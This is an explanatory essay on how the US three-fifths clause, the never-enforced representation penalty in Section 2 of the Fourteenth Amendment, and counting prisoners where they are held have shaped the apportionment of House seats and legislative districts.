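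The clause's effect is clearest in the admission of Missouri. On 1 March 1820 the House voted 91 to 82 to admit Missouri on condition that it gradually end slavery. The Senate opposed the condition, and the next day the House dropped it by 90 votes to 87. Richards counts seventeen southern seats that existed only because of the clause, and argues that without them Clay would have had little chance of winning the second vote. If all seventeen members voted with Clay, the result without them would have been 73 to 87. Missouri would still not have become a free state, since the Senate, where the clause gave no seats, could have blocked the bill, but slaveholders would have needed another way to get it admitted as a slave state.

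The historian Garry Wills goes further in a passage quoted by the Middle Passage Project. He says that Indian removal, the 1840 gag rule and the Kansas-Nebraska Act, which opened more western land to slavery, would all have failed without the clause, and that the Wilmot Proviso would have succeeded. But party leaders usually stop looking for votes once they have enough, so a bill that passed by five votes might also have passed by five in a House with fewer southerners, if leaders had persuaded or bribed a few more northern members. All these measures also needed northern votes, since the South never had a majority of the House.

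Roll-call votes don't show all of the clause's effects. Rael argues that party leaders gave southerners more than their share of federal jobs and judgeships because a party needed southern support to control the House. Southern Republicans also outvoted northern ones when Jefferson's party met privately to agree on its positions, though the northerners represented more constituents. These effects are hard to measure, but they would have given southerners influence over which bills came to a vote.

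### Comparing with a full count

In Marquette University's *What Difference Did the Constitution's Three-Fifths Clause Really Make?*, the legal historian Gordon Hylton compares the clause with counting enslaved people in full. Like the southerner in Federalist 54, he reasons that other people without a vote were counted in full, so the clause put slave states at a disadvantage. In the 1820s, northern House members outnumbered southern ones by 123 to 89. With a full count, the margin would have been about 113 to 99. By this comparison, the clause reduced the South's representation by ten seats but never deprived it of a majority.

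Compared with not counting enslaved people at all, the three-fifths clause increased the South's share of the House in the same decade. At 40,000 people per seat, Rosin puts the House without the clause's added population at 191 members, 22 fewer than it actually had, and nearly all the missing members would have been southern. The South would have held about 35 percent of the House instead of 42 percent. Under Hylton's full count of enslaved people, it would have held 47 percent.

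The answer depends on the baseline, as it does in the dispute over whether the clause limited slaveholding states' power or added to it. A count that excludes enslaved people is the better baseline for measuring how much power these states gained, because it shows how many seats each state would have had if a free person in Virginia had counted the same as a free person in Pennsylvania.

Hylton also uses his baseline to argue that the clause made no difference to the Missouri vote of 1 March. Ten or eleven more southerners would seemingly have defeated the bill, but he thinks northern absentees would then have turned up, since by his count 32 of the 39 members who did not vote were northerners. As a reader commented on the page, the House had about 186 members at the time, so only about 13 can have been absent. Hylton seems to have subtracted the votes cast from the 212 seats the House had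 in the following decade. He also leaves out the vote of 2 March, the one that a no-fifths rule would have put at risk.

Estimates for the eve of the Civil War vary even when they all compare the clause with a full count of enslaved people. Hylton thinks a full count after the 1850 census would have given the South two or three more seats. Rael, in an essay for Burin's *Picking the President* (2017), puts the gain at about seven electoral votes in 1860. Representative John Landrum of Louisiana told the House during the secession crisis that the gain would have been sixteen.

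Much of the disagreement comes from what each writer holds fixed. Landrum's figure is about right if the House had grown to represent the uncounted two-fifths of slaves, since two-fifths of 3.9 million is nearly 1.6 million and each member represented roughly 93,000 people. Rael's figure is the result if the number of seats stays the same. Hylton's is probably too low, because he puts 39 percent of the population in the South, while figures on an 1850s antislavery map reproduced by the teaching organisation Learning for Justice put about 41 percent of the white and enslaved population in the slave states.

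### The ratio inside southern states

In 1788 Madison wrote that no slave state counted slaves when it apportioned its own legislature. Some states later did. Georgia's constitution of 1798 used the three-fifths ratio for its lower house, and North Carolina adopted it for its own in 1835. Under this ratio, a plantation county with as many slaves as free people would get eight seats for every five that went to a county with the same free population and no slaves.

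According to the online encyclopedia article *Three-fifths Compromise*, the ratio enlarged slaveholders' power in southern legislatures and was an issue when West Virginia broke away from Virginia in 1863. Legislatures drew congressional districts and elected United States senators. A ratio that favoured plantation counties could therefore influence who represented a state in the Senate, even though the federal clause did not affect its number of senators.

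The federal clause gave extra weight to all voters in a slaveholding state. A state that also used the ratio for its own legislature shifted some of that weight from regions with few slaves to regions with many, so the benefit went more directly to slaveholders.

### Attempts to repeal the clause

The Louisiana Purchase of 1803 alarmed New England Federalists because the new land could become slave states, which would also get extra seats under the clause. William Ely, a Federalist from western Massachusetts, proposed a constitutional amendment to abolish the clause, and John Quincy Adams wrote an essay in 1804 supporting a rule that would count no enslaved people. Rael reports that the proposal made no progress in Congress.

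Repeal had little chance. An amendment needs the approval of three-quarters of the states, which in 1804 meant 13 of 17. Eight were southern, so the North could not have repealed the clause even if every northern state had agreed. Repeal would also have helped the Federalists against the party that had just beaten them, which made it easy to dismiss as partisan.

Federalists tried again at the Hartford Convention, a meeting of New England delegates that began in December 1814, during the war with Britain. One of its proposed amendments would have apportioned House seats and direct taxes by free population alone. Some Federalists also talked openly of leaving the Union, which Rael calls an act of political self-immolation. The war ended soon afterwards, and the party never recovered.

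Opponents of the clause kept making this argument after the party was gone. During the Missouri debates of 1820, Adams wrote in his diary that masters had "nearly a double share of representation" and that this representation "has governed the Union". In 1843 the Massachusetts legislature asked Congress for an amendment to count only free people, and the House set up a select committee on the proposal. The clause stayed in force until after the Civil War.

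### The South's declining share

Immigration and new northern industry reduced the South's share of the House from 46 percent in 1793 to 42 percent in the 1820s and 38 percent in the 1850s. But each free southerner's advantage in representation grew slightly. In 1793 the South had one member for every 26,500 free people and the North had one for every 33,800, a difference of about 28 percent. The antislavery map of the 1850s gives one member for every 68,725 white people in the slave states and one for every 91,985 in the free states, a difference of about 34 percent, which is still well short of Adams's double share.

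In 1860 the slave states had 120 of 303 electoral votes, or 40 percent. Rael estimates that they would have had 35 percent if enslaved people had not been counted and 42 percent if they had been counted fully, though he warns that such figures rest on assumptions about how Congress would have apportioned the seats. Even the largest of these shares would not have stopped a candidate who carried nearly the whole North, as Abraham Lincoln did that year. During the secession crisis, Senator Louis Wigfall of Texas said that the free states already controlled both houses of Congress and the Electoral College, or soon would.

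## Why was the Fourteenth Amendment's penalty for denying the vote never applied?

The Thirteenth Amendment ended slavery in December 1865, so the three-fifths rule no longer applied to anyone and nearly four million former slaves would count in full. But the eleven states that had seceded still allowed only white men to vote, seven of them under constitutions they had adopted since 1864. In the formula from the first section, w was about to rise from three-fifths to one while the number of voters stayed the same.

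Rosin's *Who Is Excluded from the Basis of Representation?* reconstructs what members of Congress expected from emancipation. On 1860 census figures, the eleven former Confederate states' share of the apportionment base would grow from 26 to 29 percent. Counting enslaved people had already given the slave states 18 House seats, and emancipation would add about 12 more, ten of them in the former Confederate states. Representative William Lawrence of Ohio called this "a liberal premium for treason". Republicans also had a party interest in preventing it, since they expected the new southern members to oppose them. Thaddeus Stevens of Pennsylvania, a leader of the radical Republicans, said openly that he wanted to secure "perpetual ascendancy to the party of the Union".

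### Counting voters or counting people

On the first day of the new Congress, Stevens proposed apportioning seats by the number of legal voters. A state that barred Black men from voting would then get no seats for them, and it could gain seats by letting them vote.

In January 1866, James Blaine of Maine attacked the idea of apportioning House seats by number of voters. He argued that women, children and others without a vote could have as vital an interest in legislation as voters did. He also showed that voters made up 58 percent of the population in one state and only 19 percent in another. California had 358,110 people and 207,000 voters, while Vermont had 314,369 people and 87,000 voters, so Blaine calculated that California would get eight seats and Vermont three. Indiana would get 15 seats and Massachusetts 10, though Indiana had only 9 percent more people. Massachusetts had proportionally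 fewer voters partly because many young men had left New England for the West and because the state required voters to be able to read.

Blaine's last objection was that states would compete to enlarge their electorates by dropping their literacy tests and inviting foreigners to vote. He thought this would degrade the ballot, though others might have seen it as the proposal's main advantage.

Roscoe Conkling of New York then presented the House with seat projections for a chamber of 241 members. The table shows Rosin's summary of them by region. The last row shows the plan of the Joint Committee on Reconstruction, which drafted the amendment. That plan counted everyone except members of a race that the state barred from voting.

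| Rule | New England | Middle Atlantic | Midwest | Far West | South |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-fifths rule | 27 | 66 | 65 | 22 | 61 |
| Everyone counted | 26 | 62 | 62 | 21 | 70 |
| Voters only, Black men barred | 31 | 71 | 67 | 24 | 48 |
| Voters only, Black men voting | 27 | 64 | 60 | 24 | 66 |
| Committee's plan, Black men barred | 29 | 71 | 69 | 23 | 49 |

On these figures, New England had little to fear from a voter count. If the South kept Black men from voting, New England would get 31 seats by counting voters and 29 under the committee's plan. If the South let them vote, the committee's plan would count everyone, and New England would get 26 seats instead of 27. But as Rosin points out, Conkling assumed that every adult man voted, including foreigners. Blaine's lower figures for Massachusetts came from its actual number of voters. New England could probably have kept its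 seats under a voter count, but only by loosening its own restrictions on voting.

Most of the support for counting voters came from Ohio and the states further west. Lawrence asked why it was unjust for the South to gain power from freedmen who could not vote but fair for other states to gain it from foreigners who could not. Congress kept noncitizens in the count, partly because most of them lived in the loyal states.

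### From a racial test to a proportion

The House passed the committee's plan on 31 January 1866. If a state denied the vote because of race or colour, the plan removed everyone of that race or colour from the state's count. John Farnsworth of Illinois objected that this conceded a state's right to disenfranchise people by race. John Bingham of Ohio replied that the plan no more conceded that right than the death penalty sanctioned murder.

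Other members worried that states would evade the plan. A state could require voters to own property or pass a literacy test, or bar anyone who had ever been a slave, without mentioning race. Henry Bromwell of Illinois proposed reducing each state's count by the proportion of its male citizens who could not vote, whatever the reason. John Broomall of Pennsylvania offered a similar version and accepted that it would apply to the North too. If a reading test kept one man in a hundred from voting in Massachusetts, he said, the state should lose a hundredth of its count.

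The Senate did not approve the race-based plan, and the committee replaced it with one that would cut a state's representation in proportion to the men it barred from voting. Judge Wilkins (2024), in *Citizens for Constitutional Integrity v. Census Bureau*, a federal appeals case about the clause, says it does not mention race because of fears that states would use literacy and property tests. Congress was not yet ready to ban racial restrictions on voting outright, and the Senate rejected Charles Sumner's proposal to do so by 38 to 8. The final text, which became Section 2 of the Fourteenth Amendment in 1868, let each state decide who could vote, subject to the penalty of reduced representation.

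### How the reduction works

| Words of Section 2 | Effect |
|---|---|
| "counting the whole number of persons in each State" | Replaces the three-fifths rule. Only "Indians not taxed" stay outside the count. |
| "denied" or "in any way abridged" | Covers partial obstacles as well as outright bans. Nobody has settled which obstacles qualify. |
| "any election" for federal offices, a state's legislature, or its executive and judicial officers | A state cannot avoid the penalty by letting people vote for Congress but not for governor. |
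| "male inhabitants", "twenty-one years of age", "citizens" | A state could bar women, younger people and foreigners without losing anything. |
| "except for participation in rebellion, or other crime" | A state could bar former Confederates and convicted criminals without losing anything. |
| "reduced in the proportion" | The state's whole count falls by the share of its adult male citizens whom it keeps from voting. |

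Wilkins reads the clause as now covering women and citizens aged eighteen to twenty as well.

If P is a state's population, M its number of adult male citizens, and D the number of those men whom it keeps from voting for reasons other than rebellion or crime, then

counted population = P × (1 − D/M).

If a state of 1,500,000 people with 300,000 adult male citizens denied the vote to 150,000 of them, its count for apportionment would fall by half, to 750,000. At 250,000 people per seat, it would have 3 seats instead of 6.

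Keeping 150,000 men from voting takes 750,000 people out of the count, because there are five inhabitants for every adult male citizen. The clause reduces the count proportionally rather than excluding particular people. Rosin stresses this because some lawyers have argued that the clause removes disenfranchised citizens individually, and that noncitizens should be excluded for the same reason.

Although lawyers also call Section 2 the Penalty Clause, it only cancels the advantage that each remaining voter would have gained. With all 300,000 men voting, the example state has 6 seats, or one for every 50,000 voters. If half of them lose the vote and the state keeps its 6 seats, it has one for every 25,000. If its seats are reduced to 3, it again has one for every 50,000. The counted population divided by the number of remaining voters, M − D, equals P/M however large D is.

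A state that barred Black men from voting could lose half its seats in the House, but white voters might have accepted that. In South Carolina and Mississippi, where most people were Black, letting Black men vote could mean losing control of the state government. The penalty also had no force against the smallest states, since every state keeps at least one seat. Rosin gives the example of Florida, which had 140,425 people, nearly 45 percent of them not white, and would have had one seat either way.

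### The exception for crime

The exception for crime has had more legal effect than the penalty. In Richardson v. Ramirez (1974), three Californians who had finished their sentences and parole argued that denying them the vote violated Section 1 of the Fourteenth Amendment, which guarantees equal protection of the laws. The Supreme Court ruled against them, six to three. Justice William Rehnquist reasoned for the majority that Section 1 could not have been meant to forbid disenfranchisement for crime, because Section 2 exempts it from the penalty.

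Justice Thurgood Marshall disagreed. He argued that Congress wrote Section 2 to deal with the extra seats that abolition would give the South, and that an exception to that remedy did not limit the rest of the amendment. The record of 1866 supports Marshall on Section 2's purpose, and Rehnquist himself admitted that there was little legislative history on the words about crime. But the ruling still stands, so states can disenfranchise people for felonies, even after they have served their sentences, and still have them counted in full for apportionment.

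The ruling does not protect every such law. In Hunter v. Underwood (1985), the Supreme Court struck down an Alabama provision that took the vote from people convicted of certain minor offences, because the state's 1901 constitutional convention had adopted it to disenfranchise Black people. The Court relied on Section 1, so Alabama lost no seats.

### The census of 1870

Congress first tried to apply the clause through the 1870 census. A House committee chaired by James Garfield of Ohio, a future president, searched state constitutions and laws for restrictions that would trigger the reduction. It found nine kinds, including rules about race, length of residence, property, literacy, military service, poverty and insanity. The committee reported that members had generally understood in 1866 that the clause was about Black men, but that its words covered any reason for denying the vote except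 rebellion and crime.

The committee proposed a census column for men whose right to vote was denied or abridged, but warned that the answers might be inaccurate because each man would have to judge the law as well as the facts. Census officials included the question anyway. They told enumerators that many men never tried to vote and so might not know that a state law barred them.

The enumerators recorded 40,380 such men out of 8.3 million adult male citizens, or about one in 200. In Louisiana they recorded 185 out of 159,037. If Congress had used this figure, it would have reduced Louisiana's count by about one person in 860. The Secretary of the Interior, whose department ran the census, gave the returns "but little credit". Wilkins presents the returns alongside testimony that Republican leaders in Louisiana had advised Black men not to vote in the 1868 election.

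The low figure may have been partly accurate. By 1870 most southern states had new constitutions that allowed Black men to vote, and the instructions to enumerators covered only men turned away by officials at the polls or excluded by state law. A man who stayed home because he feared violence didn't clearly fit either description.

Congress ignored the 1870 census returns on denied voting rights when it divided the seats in 1872. That year it copied the penalty clause into a statute that is still in force, but it did not assign anyone to count the people affected. The 1880 census dropped the question about denied voting rights. Meanwhile, the southern states' population for apportionment had risen by almost 14 percent.

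### The seats that disenfranchisement kept

Between about 1890 and 1910 the southern states took the vote from most Black men through poll taxes, literacy tests and other rules that did not mention race. Rael estimates the resulting electoral advantage in *Did Disenfranchisement Give the South an Electoral Advantage?* (Journal of the Civil War Era, 2016). In 1900 the states that had held slaves in 1860 had 159 electoral votes, about 35 percent of the total. If their Black residents had not been counted, they would have had 112, or 28 percent of a smaller total. Disenfranchisement therefore increased their share of electoral votes by about seven percentage points, compared with four or five from the three-fifths clause.

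The figure of 47 votes overstates the gain, because Rael's calculation allows the House to shrink. With the number of electors fixed at 447, a 28 percent share would have given the South about 125 votes, a loss of 34. Rael also warns that he is describing an extreme case in which no Black man could vote, and his South includes Maryland and Kentucky, where many still could.

Estimates by people who wanted to enforce the clause fall in a similar range. In 1906 Representative Warren Keifer of Ohio put the excess at 37 House seats, assuming that the South had disenfranchised its entire Black population. In 1964 Abram Jaffe, a population researcher at Columbia University, put it at 21, according to the NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Legal Defense Fund Suit Seeks to Unseat 21 Southern Congressmen* (1964). Texas would have lost six, Virginia four and Alabama three, while California and Illinois would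 have gained three each. Jaffe counted everyone the states kept from voting, including white people who could not pay a poll tax.

The House seats that southern states kept may have decided a presidential election. *The Five-Fifths Rule and the Unconstitutional Presidential Election of 1916* (Rosin 2013) uses the historian Morgan Kousser's figures on southern disenfranchisement to estimate how many seats Congress should have taken from those states after the 1910 census. With that reduction, Rosin found, Charles Evans Hughes would have beaten Woodrow Wilson. Wilson won by 277 electoral votes to 254, so moving a dozen votes from his states to those Hughes carried would have been enough. Rosin left the votes cast in 1916 unchanged and assumed that southern states would have accepted the loss of seats. If they had let Black men vote instead, Wilson would probably still have done worse, since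 most Black voters were Republicans at the time.

### Congress declines to act

Several members of Congress tried to revive the clause. In 1901 William Shattuc of Ohio introduced a resolution that would have ordered the census director to report how many people the states kept from voting. In 1904 Senator Thomas Platt of New York introduced a bill to cut the representation of several southern states, and Keifer's bill followed two years later. All three died in committee. George Tinkham of Massachusetts raised the issue repeatedly in the 1920s, when Congress could not agree on any apportionment after the 1920 census.

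Congress ended that deadlock in 1929 with a law that made apportionment nearly automatic. Until then, Congress had normally passed a new apportionment law after each census, which gave supporters of the clause a regular chance to amend the bill. Now the President sends Congress each state's population and the number of seats it should have, and those numbers take effect unless Congress passes a different law. The 1929 law requires the President to report "the whole number of persons in each State" and does not mention any reduction.

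Senator Patrick McNamara of Michigan made another attempt to enforce the penalty during the debate on the Civil Rights Act of 1957. He proposed a joint committee of Congress to identify the states that denied the vote and calculate how much representation each would lose. The Senate rejected his amendment, and a separate bill he introduced died in committee.

### The courts

Judges have never applied the reduction either. In *Saunders v. Wilkins* (1945), a would-be House candidate sued after Virginia's Secretary of the Commonwealth refused to certify him, arguing that the state's poll tax should have reduced its number of House seats. The appeals court called this a political question for Congress. William Sharrow refused to answer the 1960 census and argued in his defense that Section 2 required a count of disenfranchised voters. The courts upheld his conviction, and Weinfeld (1970) rejected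 the same argument in *Sharrow v. Brown*, when Sharrow challenged the 1970 census.

The most serious attempt to enforce the penalty came from the Legal Defense Fund, which had grown out of the NAACP, the leading civil rights organisation. In 1963 Daisy Lampkin, a civil rights worker in Pittsburgh, asked the Secretary of Commerce why his department was not enforcing it. According to *Lampkin v. Connor Brief for Appellants* (Bryant, Greenberg and colleagues, 1965), the census director replied that Congress would first have to give him authority and money. Lampkin and others then sued. Some were registered voters in northern and western states who said their votes counted for too little. The rest were Black citizens of Virginia, Mississippi and Louisiana whom state rules kept from voting.

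The government said the Census Bureau could not accurately identify disenfranchised people through its existing operations. Jaffe, who testified for the plaintiffs, answered that the bureau could do so with a fraction of the effort it had put into unemployment statistics. The plaintiffs' lawyers also had registration figures showing that about 69 percent of non-white adults in Louisiana were unregistered in 1960, compared with 27 percent of white adults.

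The trial court dismissed the case in 1965 because it thought the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning a concrete injury that can be traced to the defendant and that a court can remedy. The northern voters claimed that their states would gain seats, which the court called speculative. The appeals court upheld the dismissal for a different reason. McGowan (1966), in *Lampkin v. Connor*, pointed out that Congress had passed the Voting Rights Act after the suit began. The act suspended literacy tests in all three southern states, and the Supreme Court had just ruled against poll taxes. McGowan thought judges should wait to see whether these measures worked before ordering a change to the 1970 census. He added that it was too soon to conclude that Section 2 "does not mean what it appears to say".

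The Voting Rights Act removed most of the barriers that the plaintiffs had complained about, and interest in the clause faded until 2021, when a nonprofit group, Citizens for Constitutional Integrity, sued the Census Bureau over the 2020 apportionment. The group argued that registration rules and photo identification laws abridged the right to vote, so the Bureau should have reduced the states' counts.

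To prove an injury, the group had to show that its members' states, New York, Pennsylvania and Virginia, would have gained seats. A data scientist tested several versions of the calculation. When he adjusted every state for the share of its citizens who could vote, Virginia gained a seat but New York lost one. When he adjusted only Wisconsin, for its photo identification law, New York gained Wisconsin's seat. The appeals court ruled in September 2024 that this did not prove an injury, because the group had applied the clause to identification laws in Wisconsin but not in its members' own states. Nobody could say which states would gain seats if the calculation included every state's laws.

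Wilkins wrote the court's opinion and then a separate one criticising the government. At the hearing, the Bureau's lawyer could not say who would ever have standing to enforce the clause and would not say which part of the government was responsible for it. Wilkins summed up the Bureau's position as "Not it". He argued that the Bureau already calculates each state's seats in its report to the President, so it should do so correctly, and that it could at least ask experts and the public how. His separate opinion does not bind the Bureau. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Citizens For Constitutional Integrity v. Census Bureau* records no further activity after the ruling and lists the case as closed in February 2025.

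### Which obstacle mattered most

Missing data was an obstacle but probably not the decisive one. The calculation needs the number of adult citizens in each state and the number whom the state keeps from voting for reasons other than crime. Rosin notes that treating all adults as citizens would still give a partial penalty, though smaller than the true one. Congress showed in 1965 that it could work with rough measures. The Voting Rights Act suspended literacy tests in states that had used them and where fewer than half of adults had registered or voted in the 1964 election, and it had the census director identify those states. A rough figure for the South of 1900 would have been much better than no reduction. Estimating how many people an identification law keeps from voting today is harder.

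Members of Congress from the states that benefited had reason to oppose any reduction. But those states had only about 35 percent of the electoral votes in 1900, and Republicans controlled both houses when Shattuc, Platt and Keifer made their proposals, so Northern members must also have been unwilling to act. By then few of them wanted to reopen the quarrels of Reconstruction, and the clause could also have applied to literacy tests and residence rules in their own states. For the period before 1929, I would mostly blame Congress, since it could have included a reduction in any apportionment law by a majority vote.

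The lack of a clear duty to apply the penalty mattered more in later years. Under the clause, a state's count "shall be reduced," but neither the clause nor the 1872 and 1929 laws specify who must reduce it. The Census Bureau waits for instructions from Congress, which has no deadline for giving them. The rules on standing make it very hard for anyone to force the issue in court. A voter has to show which states would gain seats if the government applied the clause everywhere, and the government has not collected the necessary figures since 1870.

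### Australia's version

Australia's constitution, in force since 1901, has a similar rule that avoids the data problem. Under section 25, if a state by law disqualifies "all persons of any race" from voting for the larger house of its parliament, Australia does not count the state's residents of that race when it allocates seats in its House of Representatives. An official could apply the rule with only the text of the state's law and a census table of residents by race.

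But a state can easily evade the rule. Suppose a state of 1,500,000 people bars a race that makes up half its population. It counts as 750,000 people, as it would under the American clause if that race made up half of its adult male citizens. If the state then lets 300 men of that race vote because they own land, section 25 no longer applies and the full 1,500,000 count again. Under the American clause, the state would get back five people for each new voter, or 1,500 in all.

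When Australia's constitution took effect, Queensland and Western Australia let Aboriginal and many Asian men vote only if they owned property, which was enough to avoid the penalty as section 25 was worded. The section made little difference for Aboriginal people at first, because another section left them out of the count altogether until a referendum repealed it in 1967. Section 25 is still in the constitution, though no Australian state now bars anyone from voting because of race.

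## How do prisoners add to the political weight of the places that hold them?

The Fourteenth Amendment's penalty for denying people the vote has an exception for crime, so a state can keep prisoners from voting without lowering its population count for apportionment. Maine and Vermont are the only states that let people vote from prison. *Prison Gerrymandering Distorts Representation* (Herzig 2026) reports that in 2020 nearly 1.1 million people were in state prisons, 150,000 in federal prisons and 550,000 in local jails. The Brennan Center for Justice, the law and policy institute that published the study, advocates reform and wants the Census Bureau to collect the data every state would need to count these people at their last known address.

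The Census Bureau counts prisoners at the prison or jail where they are held. States then draw districts from its figures, and a district with a prison in it reaches the required population with fewer other residents, so each of their votes carries more weight. Reformers call this prison gerrymandering, although gerrymandering usually means drawing district lines to gain an advantage, and a prison can have this effect without anyone intending it.

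### The usual-residence rule

In the census act of 1 March 1790, the First Congress told census takers to record everyone by their "usual place of abode". The Census Bureau's usual-residence rule comes from that phrase. A person's usual residence may differ from their legal residence and from the address where they vote or would like to be counted.

Before every census, the Census Bureau reviews its detailed rules on where to count people. The rules for 2020, published in the Federal Register in February 2018, rest on three principles. The Bureau counts people at their usual residence. It counts people in certain group facilities, including prisons and jails, at the facility where they are on Census Day, 1 April. It counts anyone without a usual residence wherever that person is on that day.

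The Bureau justified the rule for prisoners by saying that most people in prison live and sleep there most of the time, so counting them anywhere else would fit the 1790 principle less well. This argument is reasonable for prisons but poor for jails. Someone arrested on 30 March and released on 2 April sleeps at home for the rest of the year, yet the Bureau counts that person at the jail.

Almost everyone who wrote to the Bureau disagreed with its rule of counting prisoners at the prison. Walsh (2016), in *Prison Policy Initiative dispels the myth*, reports that 96 percent of the 162 comments on prisoners in 2015 favoured home addresses. When the Bureau asked again in 2016, all but 24 of the 77,887 comments about prisoners favoured home addresses, and four supported counting people at the prison. The 2016 result probably reflects an organised campaign, and the Bureau did not have to follow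 the majority. It kept the rule, but offered to help any state that wanted to count its prisoners at their home addresses in its own redistricting data.

### Students and soldiers

*Once, Only Once, and in the Right Place* (2006), the National Research Council's review of the residence rules, describes how the census has changed where it counts college students. In 1850 census takers recorded them with the families they boarded with. By the late nineteenth century they mostly recorded them at their parents' homes. In 1950 the Bureau began counting them at college, because most spent about nine months of the year there and parents often forgot to list them. Large numbers of veterans had also just gone to college with government help.

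College students are the best precedent for the prison rule. The National Research Council quotes a writer who calls them "individually transient" but a permanent part of the local population as a class, and the same is true of prisoners. But adult students who are citizens can register to vote in the college town, so students add to V, the number of voters, as well as to the population count, while prisoners add only to C, the number of counted non-voters.

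The Bureau counts boarding-school pupils, unlike prisoners, at their parents' homes. Pupils too sleep elsewhere for most of the year, but they are young, depend on their parents and will probably go back to them. The Bureau also counts patients in residential treatment centres at home, if they have one, because their stays are usually temporary.

The Census Bureau's rules for soldiers abroad also depend on ties to a place. *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), the Bureau's proposal for the next census, explains that before 1970 it normally credited overseas troops to no state. During the Vietnam War it began adding them to the state each had named on joining up, and in 1990 it did the same for all the Defense Department's overseas employees. Several states sued, but in Franklin v. Massachusetts (1992) the Supreme Court upheld the Bureau's choice, saying that usual residence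 could include "some element of allegiance or enduring tie to a place".

For the 2020 census, the Bureau distinguished between troops stationed overseas and troops deployed there for a short time from a base in the United States. It added the stationed troops to their home state's total for apportionment only. It counted deployed troops at their American base, because they would soon return to it. One person wrote to the Bureau to oppose this change, arguing that it would weaken the case for counting prisoners at the prison.

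The case for counting prisoners where they are held is weaker because, according to Herzig, the vast majority return to their home communities. Herzig also points out that American diplomats typically spend 20 years of a 30-year career abroad, while people in prison serve less than three years on average. The Census Bureau has considered expected return and lasting ties for soldiers, pupils and patients, but for prisoners it has considered only where they sleep.

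### One prison in districts of different sizes

A prison adds more weight to its neighbours' votes when fewer other people share the district. The table shows this effect for a prison of 1,320 people, about the size of the state penitentiary in Anamosa, Iowa, in three kinds of district. The last column is the district's total counted population divided by its population outside the prison, assuming that the same share of free residents votes everywhere.

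| District | People counted | Prisoners' share | Weight of a free resident's vote, where 1 is a district with no prisoners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average US House district, 2020 | 761,169 | 0.2% | 1.002 |
| State legislative district of 20,000 | 20,000 | 6.6% | 1.07 |
| City ward of 1,380 | 1,380 | 96% | 23 |

Prisoners affect the apportionment of House seats among the states even less. Only people locked up outside their home state change it, and most of those are in federal prisons. If one state had held all 150,000 federal prisoners of 2020, and all had come from other states, it would have gained about a fifth of a seat. In fact they are spread over many states, and a state that receives some also sends others away. New York lost a seat after the 2020 census by 89 people, so prisoners could occasionally decide one. But counting them doesn't favour a whole region as the three-fifths clause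 did.

After the 2000 census, the small town of Anamosa divided its roughly 5,500 people into four wards of nearly equal population, as the one-person-one-vote standard seemed to require. Almost everyone in Ward 2 was in the penitentiary, and fewer than 60 residents lived outside it. Those residents elected one council member, as did the nearly 1,400 people in each of the other wards. In 2005, Danny Young won the Ward 2 seat with two write-in votes, from his wife and a neighbour.

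In Anamosa, the townspeople in the other three wards lost influence, although critics usually describe prison gerrymandering as a transfer of influence from cities to the countryside. Kajstura (2026), writing for the Prison Policy Initiative, the advocacy group that has led the campaign against the practice since the early 2000s, says that a single prison can easily make up most of a city council district. A record number of local governments, most of them rural places with a prison, corrected their own figures after the 2020 census.

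### State legislatures

Moving prisoners from cities to the countryside affects representation in state legislatures. More than 70 percent of the prisons built since the 1970s are in rural towns, according to Herzig, while 78 percent of arrests happen in metropolitan areas. In 2023 Johnson State Prison held 4.5 percent of Georgia's state prisoners, but only 0.1 percent of the state's prisoners came from the surrounding county.

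Herzig estimated the effect on the lower houses of 11 state legislatures. Nobody has a national list of prisoners' home addresses, so Herzig used a data set that assigns state prisoners to the county that sentenced them and distributes them among that county's census blocks by race. A block with 1 percent of the county's Black residents receives 1 percent of the Black prisoners the county sentenced. Herzig then checked whether each existing district was still within 5 percent of the average population, the limit states usually must meet. The range in the table is the population gap between the largest and smallest districts as a share of the average.

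| State | Districts | Districts outside the 5% limit with prisoners at home | Range in census data | Range with prisoners at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 30 | 1 | 9% | 10% |
| Arkansas | 100 | 4 | 7% | 16% |
| Georgia | 180 | 0 | 3% | 7% |
| Illinois | 118 | 0 | 0% | 4% |
| Louisiana | 105 | 9 | 10% | 13% |
| Mississippi | 122 | 13 | 10% | 18% |
| New Mexico | 70 | 10 | 10% | 12% |
| North Carolina | 120 | 8 | 10% | 11% |
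| Ohio | 99 | 17 | 10% | 17% |
| Texas | 150 | 23 | 10% | 13% |
| West Virginia | 100 | 19 | 10% | 14% |

Of the 1,194 districts, 104, or about 9 percent, would break the limit. This number depends partly on how closely the mapmakers had balanced the districts. West Virginia's already differed by 10 percent, so a small change pushed many over the limit. Georgia's differed by only 3 percent, and none crossed the limit even though the gap more than doubled. The growth in the gap is a better guide to how far prisoners distort a map, and by that measure Arkansas, Mississippi and Ohio stand out.

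The study also used a computer to draw 5,000 maps for each state from census data and another 5,000 with prisoners counted at their estimated home addresses. Eight of the states have enough Black residents living close together to form districts with a Black majority. Counting prisoners at home produced, on average, a total of 14 more such districts across the eight states, nearly six of them in Georgia and none in Texas. In Ohio, no map drawn from the census data had a Black-majority district inside Columbus, while some of the adjusted maps had two.

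These are averages over computer-drawn maps, and a real legislature might draw none of the extra districts. Herzig also chose the 11 states partly for their high incarceration rates, large racial gaps in imprisonment or gerrymandered maps, so the results can't be scaled up to the whole country. But the data leave out federal prisons and local jails, and including them would probably make the effect larger.

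Most estimates of how many voters are affected also come from advocates. Kajstura says that nearly half of the US population now lives in a place that has acted against prison gerrymandering. In places that still use the uncorrected count, most people lose only a little political weight, because the loss is spread among everyone outside a prison district. She also reports that the ten worst cases in state legislatures after the 2020 census were mostly in rural states, and that the two parties held nearly equal numbers of those seats.

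### Prisons in the wrong place

Even if prisoners should be counted at the prison, the Census Bureau has to find it. *Coverage of Prisons and Detention Facilities in the 2020 Census* (Garcia, Finlay and colleagues, 2024), a working paper by six Bureau researchers, compared the Bureau's address list with Justice Department lists of 6,535 prisons, jails and juvenile facilities. More than 99.5 percent of the facilities were on the Bureau's list. Among the records that matched, the Bureau had counted people at 86.8 percent, listed 4.2 percent as vacant and not counted the remaining 9.1 percent.

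Those gaps are less serious than they look, because the facilities where the Bureau did count people held 97.4 percent of the inmates. The missed facilities tended to be small, and some had closed before the census or emptied during the pandemic. But the paper tested only whether the Bureau had counted anyone at each facility, not whether it had recorded the right number of people or placed them on the right block, which is what matters for drawing districts.

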